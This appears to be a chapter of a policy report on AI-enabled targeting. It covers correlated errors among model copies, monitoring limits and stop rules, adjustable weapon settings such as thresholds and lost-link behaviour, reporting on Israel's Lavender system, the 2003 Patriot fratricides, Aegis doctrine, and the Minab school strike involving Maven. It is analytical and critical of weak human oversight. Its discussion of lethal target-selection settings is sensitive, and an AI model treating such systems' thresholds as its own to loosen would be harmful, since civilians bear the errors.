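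Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes than human observers, who differ in eyesight, experience and tiredness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which institutions that all use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. In the field, copies looking at different scenes won't always err together, but they may when the same weather or camouflage covers the whole front.

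Suppose an operation checks 100 civilian vehicles, and each check has on average a 5 per cent chance of wrongly marking the vehicle as military. If 100 observers each check one vehicle and err independently, the chance of 15 or more errors is about 1 in 7,000.

Now let copies of one model do the checking. In 19 operations out of 20, conditions suit the model and it wrongly marks about 2 per cent of the vehicles. In the other one, rain has darkened the tarpaulins on the trucks and it wrongly marks 60 per cent. The average is still five errors per operation:

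0.95 × 2.1 + 0.05 × 60 = 5

| Who checks the 100 vehicles | Average errors | Chance of no errors | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers who err independently | 5 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Copies of a model that fails in the rain | 5 | 11% | 5% |
| Copies that are always all right or all wrong | 5 | 95% | 5% |

A report that gave only the average error rate would show no difference between the three. The difference matters greatly to a commander, because the second force will wrongly mark about 60 civilian vehicles in one operation out of 20. Likewise, a shared fault could make a force miss most of an enemy's launchers on one night. The copies also look better than the observers most of the time. Even after ten operations, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) that it hasn't yet rained and nobody has discovered the problem with the tarpaulins.

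Shared errors also weaken cross-checks. If two independent observers each wrongly mark 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, both will wrongly mark any given civilian vehicle 0.25 per cent of the time. If the second observer is instead a copy of the same model, given the same picture, it will repeat the first one's errors and the figure will stay at 5 per cent.

Using a different model to check the first may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models acting as judges also overrated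 weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The study used exam questions rather than intelligence reports, but its results suggest that a second chatbot would have been a poor check on the ship's cargo.

Vision models show a similar pattern. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that machines tend to repeat other machines' mistakes, while people make different ones. That is a reason to have a person check the machine's output. But *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found a fair degree of consistency between different people's errors, and observers given the same bad briefing will probably share even more of them.

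*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether such agreement is excessive depends on how much one would expect from independent models. Some images are hard, and two unrelated models will both miss a truck hidden by fog. Shared misses are a problem for the commander whatever their cause, and a radar or a person near the road would be a better check than another camera model. One advantage of identical copies is that once engineers fix a fault, they can correct every copy, which is impossible with a hundred observers.

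### What to track and when to stop

A unit can't observe its model's true error rate during a war, but it can watch for signs that something has changed. The limits below are examples, and a real unit would set its own based on its test results.

| What the unit tracks | What a change could mean | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marks that reviewers reject | A new kind of false mark, or reviewers who have stopped checking | 19 in 100, where 10 is normal |
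| Results on vehicles the unit has already identified | Unfamiliar conditions or gradual decline | 4 false marks on 20 civilian vehicles |
| Disagreement between the camera and another sensor | Deception or a degraded sensor | Twice the usual rate over a day |
| Weather, range and target type | Use outside the operating envelope | Any condition without test evidence |
| Model version and age of reference data | Tampering, an untested update or stale records | Any version that differs from the approved one |
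| Sources for claims in AI-written reports | Invented content | Any claim behind an attack that nobody can trace |

If the usual rate is 10 rejections per 100 marks, chance alone would produce 19 or more in about one of every 200 batches of 100. For a detector with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, four or more false marks on 20 civilian vehicles would happen by chance about once in 60 tests. Either result justifies checking whether the model has failed, though neither proves that it has.

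A sudden fall in rejections deserves the same attention. If reviewers who normally reject ten marks in 100 reject none, either the detector has improved greatly or they are approving marks without checking them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A supervisor can test the reviewers by adding a few marks known to be false, as long as the software keeps these from reaching a weapon.

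Stopping at every alarm would make the system useless. If a unit tracks five measures and each gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of days, the unit will get a false alarm on about one day in ten. After a first alarm, the commander could restrict the software to suggesting where analysts should point a camera while someone investigates. Some events should stop use at once, such as an unexplained attack on a friendly or protected target, a sign of tampering, or the loss of a way to cancel attacks that was a condition of approval. Other units with the same version could fail in the same way, so the unit should warn them immediately.

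Software can enforce some limits by itself. The National Academies committee describes monitors that compare an AI system's output with preset limits and take control if the output exceeds them. Such a monitor can keep a munition inside its search area, but it can't correct the label if the system mislabels an object. If munitions can't receive orders after launch, a stop order applies only to those not yet launched.

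## Which settings can be adjusted, and what does each one change?

Several settings of an AI-enabled weapon or decision-support system can still be adjusted after development. Some affect how often the system is wrong, and others limit how much harm an error can do. Not every system offers all of them. US policy mostly leaves open who should control each one, so the last column of this table is a suggestion.

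| Setting | What a change does | Who should be allowed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Raising it gives fewer false marks but more missed targets | The commander, within the range that testers covered |
| Permitted target classes | Adding a class exposes a new kind of object to attack | The commander, from a list that testers and lawyers have approved |
| Area | Enlarging it puts more civilians, and perhaps untested terrain, in front of the sensor | The commander, for each mission |
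| Duration | Extending it gives the surroundings more time to change after launch | The commander, for each mission |
| Number of engagements | Lowering it limits the harm from a fault that repeats | The commander, for each mission |
| Human approval or supervision only | With approval, nothing happens until a person acts; under supervision, the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it | A senior commander named in the orders |
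| Behaviour when the link is lost | The weapon returns, destroys itself or carries on attacking | The same senior commander, before launch |
| Software version | A new version can alter the effect of every other setting | The programme office, with the commander's agreement |

Operators should generally be free to tighten a setting, but loosening it should require approval from whoever set it. An operator who sees a school bus enter the search area can't wait for a brigade headquarters to shrink the area. Missile defence is an exception, because an operator who raises the threshold there may let a missile through.

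A larger area or longer duration gives the weapon more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a munition monitors a road that 30 civilian vehicles use every hour, and it wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of them as targets. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mark is 14 per cent in one hour and 59 per cent in six.

A limit on engagements caps the damage from errors but doesn't make them less likely. When rain made copies of one model mark about 60 civilian vehicles as targets, a limit of five attacks for the whole force would have spared at least 55 of them.

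An opponent can trigger the lost-link setting by jamming the radio. If the commander has chosen "carry on attacking" for a weapon that normally needs human approval, jamming in effect removes that requirement. The American directive limits attacks to a set time and area. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, interprets it as also requiring a weapon to return to base or destroy itself if it can't complete its mission within its limits and can't get new instructions. Deveraux notes that this burdens units with poor communications, which are also the units most likely to want such weapons.

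### The threshold

In the district with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, the detector marked 18 military and 49 civilian vehicles. Suppose the staff raise the threshold until recall falls to 70 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles marked | 18 | 14 |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 49 | 5 |
| Military vehicles missed | 2 | 6 |
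| Precision | 27% | 74% |

At the higher threshold, the detector falsely marks 44 fewer civilian vehicles but misses four more military ones. Lowering the threshold again adds 48 marks, of which only four, or about 8 per cent, are military. The average precision of 27 per cent obscures this low rate because it includes the 14 military vehicles that the detector finds at either threshold.

Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing a military vehicle is at least 11 times as bad as wrongly marking a civilian one (44 / 4). In the other district, where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same change marks 40 more military vehicles and 36 more civilian ones, so the ratio is 0.9 (36 / 40).

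An engineer can calculate these ratios, but the commander has to decide whether finding more launchers justifies the false marks, because the commander knows how the marks will be used and is responsible for the result. If a false mark takes up five minutes of an analyst's time, a commander protecting a convoy may gladly accept 44 of them to find four more launchers. If the staff intend to strike the marked vehicles, those 44 could be carrying families. The duty to verify targets remains at any threshold, and even at the higher one about one mark in four is civilian.

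If nobody asks the commander to choose a threshold, the engineer's default stays in place. Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score, a standard measure that treats a missed target and a false mark as equally bad. That is sensible for comparing detectors in a laboratory, but few commanders would choose it near a village. The engineer could instead show the commander the table above, filled in with numbers for the planned area.

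The threshold also affects how carefully people can check each mark. At five minutes per mark, reviewing 67 marks takes more than five and a half hours, and reviewing 19 takes just over an hour and a half. A staff that lowers the threshold without adding reviewers will probably spend less time on each mark, even though more of the marks are wrong.

### What journalists found about Lavender

The most detailed public account of officers changing such settings in a war is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call into the Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. It draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

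According to these officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In a 2023 presentation, an Israeli officer described a tool that Human Rights Watch (2024) believes was Lavender or was based on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the model examples of known militants but no confirmed examples of civilians, and the model then searches the rest of the population for people who resemble the militants. A person's rating could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant. It could also rise if they often changed phones or addresses, as displaced civilians also do.

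A rating has no effect until someone sets a threshold. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, legal researcher Woodcock and computer scientist Rehak explain that everyone rated above the threshold becomes a target.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. Abraham was told that the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons for each name.

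This "accuracy" is precision, because the staff checked only people whom the software had marked. If they checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true share of errors was probably between 7 and 14 per cent. If it was 10 per cent, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. That would be less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's other residents, so even a very low false-positive rate would have produced thousands of errors. Affiliation with Hamas is also a broader category than membership of its military wing, and the published account doesn't explain how the checkers separated the two.

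The figure also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors constantly demanded more. Suppose, as an invented example, that Lavender marks 25,000 people at a high threshold, 90 per cent of them correctly. The staff then lower the threshold, which adds 12,000 people, only 60 per cent of them correctly marked. Precision over the whole list falls to about 80 per cent, and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 2,500 to 7,300.

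The definition of a target changed as well. B. said the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then listed police officers and civil defence workers as targets. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. Raising the threshold can't correct this, because a model trained on civil defence workers as examples of militants may give other civil defence workers very high ratings.

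People still approved the targets, but by these accounts they checked much less. B. spent about 20 seconds on each one, only to confirm that the target was a man. That would not catch what B. called the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to support each Lavender prediction was cut from two to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers used none. Its sources said vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, much longer than B.'s 20 seconds, so practice may have varied between units.

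Other limits also changed. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said this limit dropped to five after a week and later rose again. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person came home, and the air force often bombed the house, usually at night. Three sources said it used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save more expensive ones. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

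Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought analysts shouldn't spend time on junior militants in wartime, and accepted that this meant attacking some people by mistake.

The accounts don't fully agree on timing. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others dated the approval to rely on Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. The Washington Post's reporting, which drew on documents and more than a dozen people, strengthens the case that the scores existed and that staff reduced the checks. It also found that reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and a commander who doesn't know that a target came from a score has no reason to ask about the threshold.

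### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In its published reply to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of operatives whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and require commanders to assess each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm. The military added that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and rejected any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It later told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

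The dispute continued in 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary produced by the Guardian. The film draws on 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times' *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The military again denied letting AI select targets, Ben Kimon reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026).

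The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the head of the military's own data science centre spoke of ranking people and setting a threshold. The claim about independent checks is more plausible because it describes what the directives require, and officers may have had such a rule and ignored it under pressure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) adds that, without such access, it is difficult to identify what part the software played in a particular attack.

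In the +972 opinion piece *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a human signature reveals very little when officers approve thousands of targets within seconds. Treating human approval as an on-off setting hides this problem. If the reports are right, approval was still required even as the check behind it shrank from two pieces of intelligence to the sound of a man's voice. An order that requires human approval should therefore specify what the person must check and how long they will have.

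### Choosing settings before the pressure starts

In 2025, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommended that commanders set when, where and in what context their staff may use decision-support software, and prepare their forces to adapt its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. It also recommended exams for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and a responsible AI officer in each unit to record the software's flaws and the users' mistakes.

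A threshold that suits an empty plain may be far too low beside a village, so it makes sense to adapt settings. But the officers in Gaza also described adapting them to risk tolerance, day by day and under pressure for more targets. CSET warns that organisations may rely too heavily on such software in extreme situations, when risk tolerance is high. A commander could reduce this danger by writing down the permitted changes before the operation, for example a threshold of 0.8 within two kilometres of houses and 0.6 elsewhere. The orders would also list the acceptable reasons for a change, which would not include a shortage of targets.

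Deveraux proposes a similar approach for autonomous weapons, though the monograph is not official US policy. Deveraux argues that people always control these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux therefore wants policy to define the human judgment needed before launch and to stop concentrating on what an operator can do afterwards. The proposal is organised around certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

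Certification requires the people who plan and operate these missions to pass a course with academic work and simulated missions. Authority means that orders specify which level of command may release each weapon. A division might control weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could control less controversial ones. Deveraux warns that keeping this authority at the highest level would make a tactical tool too hard to use.

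The restrictions include a few general bans, perhaps on attacking people or wheeled vehicles, and a checklist that staff would fill in for each mission. They would list flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may operate without human contact, which targets it may attack in each phase, and the tactical reason for using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications. For accountability, units would investigate unintended attacks with technical help and report them to a shared database, much as the American military does for aviation accidents.

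In one of Deveraux's scenarios, loitering munitions watch a main supply route and may attack a group of three or more vehicles, or a fuel tanker. An aid convoy or a line of buses evacuating civilians would also meet the three-vehicle rule. The rule is safe only if the staff know who else uses the road and have set a time limit short enough that this information stays accurate. The checklist also leaves out the threshold and the expected number of false marks, which a careful staff would add.

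Another scenario has a unit supervising a swarm of defensive drones from a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the operator may stop supervising and join the fight. Deveraux accepts that such situations call for less certainty about targets. The swarm attacks only airborne targets, but these can include aircraft with people on board, and Deveraux notes that friendly aircraft may be difficult to tell from enemy ones. Ending supervision would be riskier still for weapons that attack vehicles on a road full of refugees.

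### When does a change need a new legal review?

Changing a setting may make a weapon behave differently from the version the lawyers reviewed. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, discusses a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the weapon's sensors stop recognising them. To stay effective, a force might have to update the software within hours.

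American policy requires a legal review of every "new or modified" weapon. In the Army, a central legal office normally does this review. If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the earlier legal opinion no longer holds and the office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough think this office can't keep up with the pace of change seen in Ukraine. They also leave open the question of when retraining a model on new enemy tactics amounts to a substantial change.

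The wording is fairly clear for some settings. A smaller area or a shorter time limit shouldn't require a new review. Adding trucks to the target list of a munition approved for launchers probably does require one, because it changes the intended use. Removing human approval probably does too, if lawyers reviewed the weapon on the assumption that a person would approve each strike.

The threshold is harder to classify. Changing a threshold that the maker designed to be adjustable does not alter the weapon, but in the vehicle example the lower threshold produces ten times as many false marks. American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or falls into a prohibited category. A lower threshold might not change any of these answers. But reviewers also assess restrictions on use, and a restriction written for a false-positive rate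 of 0.5 per cent may be far too lenient at 5 per cent. Whatever the reviewers decide, the commander still has to take precautions in each attack.

McKee and Colclough propose three reforms. Legal advisors in the unit could do an initial review, and a higher level could give final approval later. Alternatively, the Army could review a basic system once and let lawyers at the theatre level, who cover a whole region of operations, review changes to it. Or the central office could set up a faster board, with AI helping to sort the cases. The first option would be quickest, but a brigade's lawyer may be unable to tell how retraining has changed a model.

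Reviewing the basic system once seems the most promising option if the review also approves a range of settings. Lawyers might approve the launcher-hunting munition for any threshold above 0.7, and for any retrained model that passes a fixed set of tests with civilian vehicles. The unit could then make changes within that range in hours and would need a lawyer only to go beyond it. The fixed tests are the weak point, because retraining can introduce errors that nobody thought to test for. For example, a retrained model that associates tyres with tanks might pass every test with logging trucks but still mark a heap of silage as a target, because farmers often weigh down the plastic sheets over silage with old tyres.

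## What happened when users misunderstood their systems?

The American Patriot air-defence system followed programmed rules instead of a trained model, so its engineers could have written down exactly what it would do. Its users still misunderstood it, and two of its settings contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody had narrowed its rule for recognising enemy missiles to the missiles Iraq might own, and an officer either forgot or didn't know that its automatic firing mode was on.

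### The Tornado

Patriot crews in Iraq were there to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

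The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

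| What the crew or the planners lacked | Who could have supplied it | Would it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's rule for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, so it was very broad | Patriot's engineers, with intelligence staff who knew what Iraq had | Probably, if someone had then narrowed the rule |
| A friendly aircraft descending towards the base could match that rule | Air planners, working with someone who knew the rule | Probably, because they could have moved the route |
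| The Tornado's IFF had a fault | Nobody at the time, as the aircrew didn't know; a check after take-off might have revealed it | Almost certainly, because a working IFF reply would have prevented the attack |
| What else was flying nearby | Battalion headquarters, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Probably, in the inquiry's view |

The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The investigators thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure in the Tornado's IFF might have stopped that signal too.

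The conflict between the route and the rule was probably the hardest problem to spot beforehand, because air planners knew the route, Patriot's engineers knew the rule, and neither looked alarming on its own. A technical advisor who went through the rule with the planners could have found the conflict before the war, even without knowing that any particular aircraft would have a faulty IFF.

### The F/A-18

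After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units switched their launchers to standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system engaged anything.

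On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor steered into it, killing the pilot.

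The tactical director needed to know that, in this mode, "ready" meant "fire". Anyone who knew both settings could have explained this in a few seconds, which would almost certainly have saved the pilot. The new precaution had made the system harder to understand, because an order that sounded like preparation now removed the last barrier to an attack.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who in its view had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because blaming the training supports a warning about automatic mode that Hawley gave the Army in 1992. But other inquiries reached similar conclusions about the training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot operated largely automatically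 and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

### Why the Army trusted automatic mode

Hawley traces automatic mode back to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were of little concern at that height, but they are common at the lower altitudes where Patriot operates. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. After Patriot fired automatically at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had great confidence in it.

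In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper applying existing research on automation to air defence, and urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be careful, but they didn't follow the advice. Over the next decade the Army put less experienced soldiers in its crews and gave them less training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of what was happening around them. A senior warrant officer on the investigation later told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

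The base rate of enemy missiles was extremely low. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. It may have destroyed all nine, though the Defense Science Board counted the last only as a probable success. Patriot's two wrong engagements made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, but amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties. A commander who knew only the rate per sortie would have had little reason to worry about automatic mode.

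The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less optimistic about what operators can do, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then suddenly taking over. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be effectively fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

The Army changed its training, and trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that crews still left their posts before becoming really proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

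Too little trust can also be dangerous. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Getting that permission often takes longer than a crew has to engage a ballistic missile. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. In a large missile attack, a crew that insists on checking every target could let many missiles through.

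### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can also fire automatically, but the Navy gives its users more control over how it does so than Patriot's operators had. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes how the captain and crew prepare "doctrine statements" before a mission. These rules set which objects the system should treat as threats, based on characteristics such as speed, altitude and direction, and how much it may do without a person. The crew can test the rules and switch them on or off as the situation changes. Hawley explains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

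Writing the rules forces a crew to learn them. Patriot officers writing their own rule for anti-radiation missiles would have had to ask which of these missiles Iraq owned and what else might fly like one. The British inquiry thought someone should have asked this. Hawley names submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as places where people stay alert to small errors, and excludes the Army's Patriot units from that group. Hawley doesn't discuss Aegis.

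The Navy's practice hasn't prevented terrible mistakes. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes this largely to automation bias. The system had marked the airliner with a fighter icon, and the crew believed it despite contradictory data. The Navy's investigation put more weight on stress in the control room, because the ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

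Determining whether Aegis is safer than Patriot would require counting each system's wrong engagements per flight under similar conditions. The better argument for the Navy's method is that commanders must state in advance what the system may attack.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. An American analyst had recorded the simple fact that was missing in this case about seven years before the strike.

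Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account for a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. Its headline overstates AI's role, since the findings it reports also include old intelligence and staff cuts.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, across from a naval base that appears to have been the real target. By 2017, the school apparently had its own walls and entrances. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official target database.

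The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Outdated databases had also contributed to the Belgrade embassy bombing.

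American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. With Maven's help, staff built and vetted lists of proposed targets in minutes, a job that once took hours. Even if only one entry in 1,000 is wrong, a force striking at that scale should still expect to hit about one wrong place on the first day.

Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab. Palantir or the Pentagon's Maven office could have told them beforehand whether the software checked for this. Officers would then have known that finding old records was still their job, though the answer wouldn't have revealed the school. Whether it would have changed the outcome depends on what they did next, and they had very little time.

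Knowing what the analyst knew would almost certainly have prevented the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said the military would have removed the site from its list if anyone had identified it as a school.

### The checks that might have found it

Albergotti describes how the American military normally handles a fixed target like this one. Military lawyers examine a list of targets that Central Command has compiled over decades. People look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images.

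In that last step, the software could probably have found the new walls, but reviewers would normally use it only if they were already suspicious. Reviewers who saw one old image and an entry calling the site military had little reason to be. Running the comparison automatically on every fixed target would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to examine many harmless changes, such as new roofs and parked trucks.

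American doctrine also has an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used vetting.

Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site.

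If checking a target takes half an hour, one person needs 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to check 1,000 targets. Ten people need a little over one week. They could plausibly have checked the first day's fixed targets before the war, since many had probably been on the list for years. They would still have missed the school if they had consulted only the official database. A recent satellite image, or the public business listings in which Reuters found the school, would have been enough to identify it.

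### Who was to blame?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered intelligence and built the target lists. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in much more information and even an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible if someone has set up the software to do such a search. But it is weak evidence about Maven as Central Command was using it in February, when the system had the old record and gave no warning. The article also appeared in March, long before Bloomberg reported that Maven had been expected to catch stale intelligence.

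Sources disagree about how the school became a target. Albergotti thinks the compound was probably on the list people had built up over decades. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, apparently on the basis of Central Command's preliminary assessment. Klare also calls AI's role in the strike unclear, and quotes officials who told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error. Both accounts could be partly right, since software could have proposed or ranked a site that people had entered into a database many years earlier.

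Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim may well describe the company's contract accurately. If so, the staff were reportedly relying on the software for a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job. This was dangerous because each side could assume the other would do the check, leaving it undone.

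Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism.

Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon. In 2022 it published a plan for reducing civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry out the plan. Experts who examined more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Crootof argues that the Pentagon knew how to prevent such mistakes and then dismantled the offices doing the work. She thinks putting a person in the loop is not enough, because people defer to machines and interpret ambiguous facts to fit what they expect.

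Crootof's argument fits the reported facts better than blaming only the analysts or only the software. The analyst noticed the school in 2019, but the institution had no reliable way to get the correction to the people planning the strike. However, Crootof wrote in April, before most of the details were public, and nobody can show that the dismantled offices would have caught this case. Her account also leaves a question about individual commanders, because an officer who knew that the records were old and the checkers had gone could have asked for slower strikes, or for fresh images of fixed targets near towns.

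The military's report might settle some of this. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but as of September the Pentagon had not released it. The most important missing details are who added the school to the strike list, what the screen showed about the record's age, and whether anyone asked for vetting.

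### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which also summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity, and Central Command has strengthened how it reviews and refreshes planned targets before a strike.

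Maven still can't correct the official databases by itself, and Pentagon officials say it does not independently add or remove targets. If an analyst rejects a flagged target but nobody updates the database, the same entry could appear on another list.

Maven now does at least some of what staff reportedly expected of it in February, which creates a subtler risk that officers will treat an unflagged target as a checked one. If a list of 1,000 targets has ten stale entries, and the software catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, staff get about 58 warnings, of which only eight are correct. The remaining two stale entries get no warning, and officers who rely on the warnings could still attack both.

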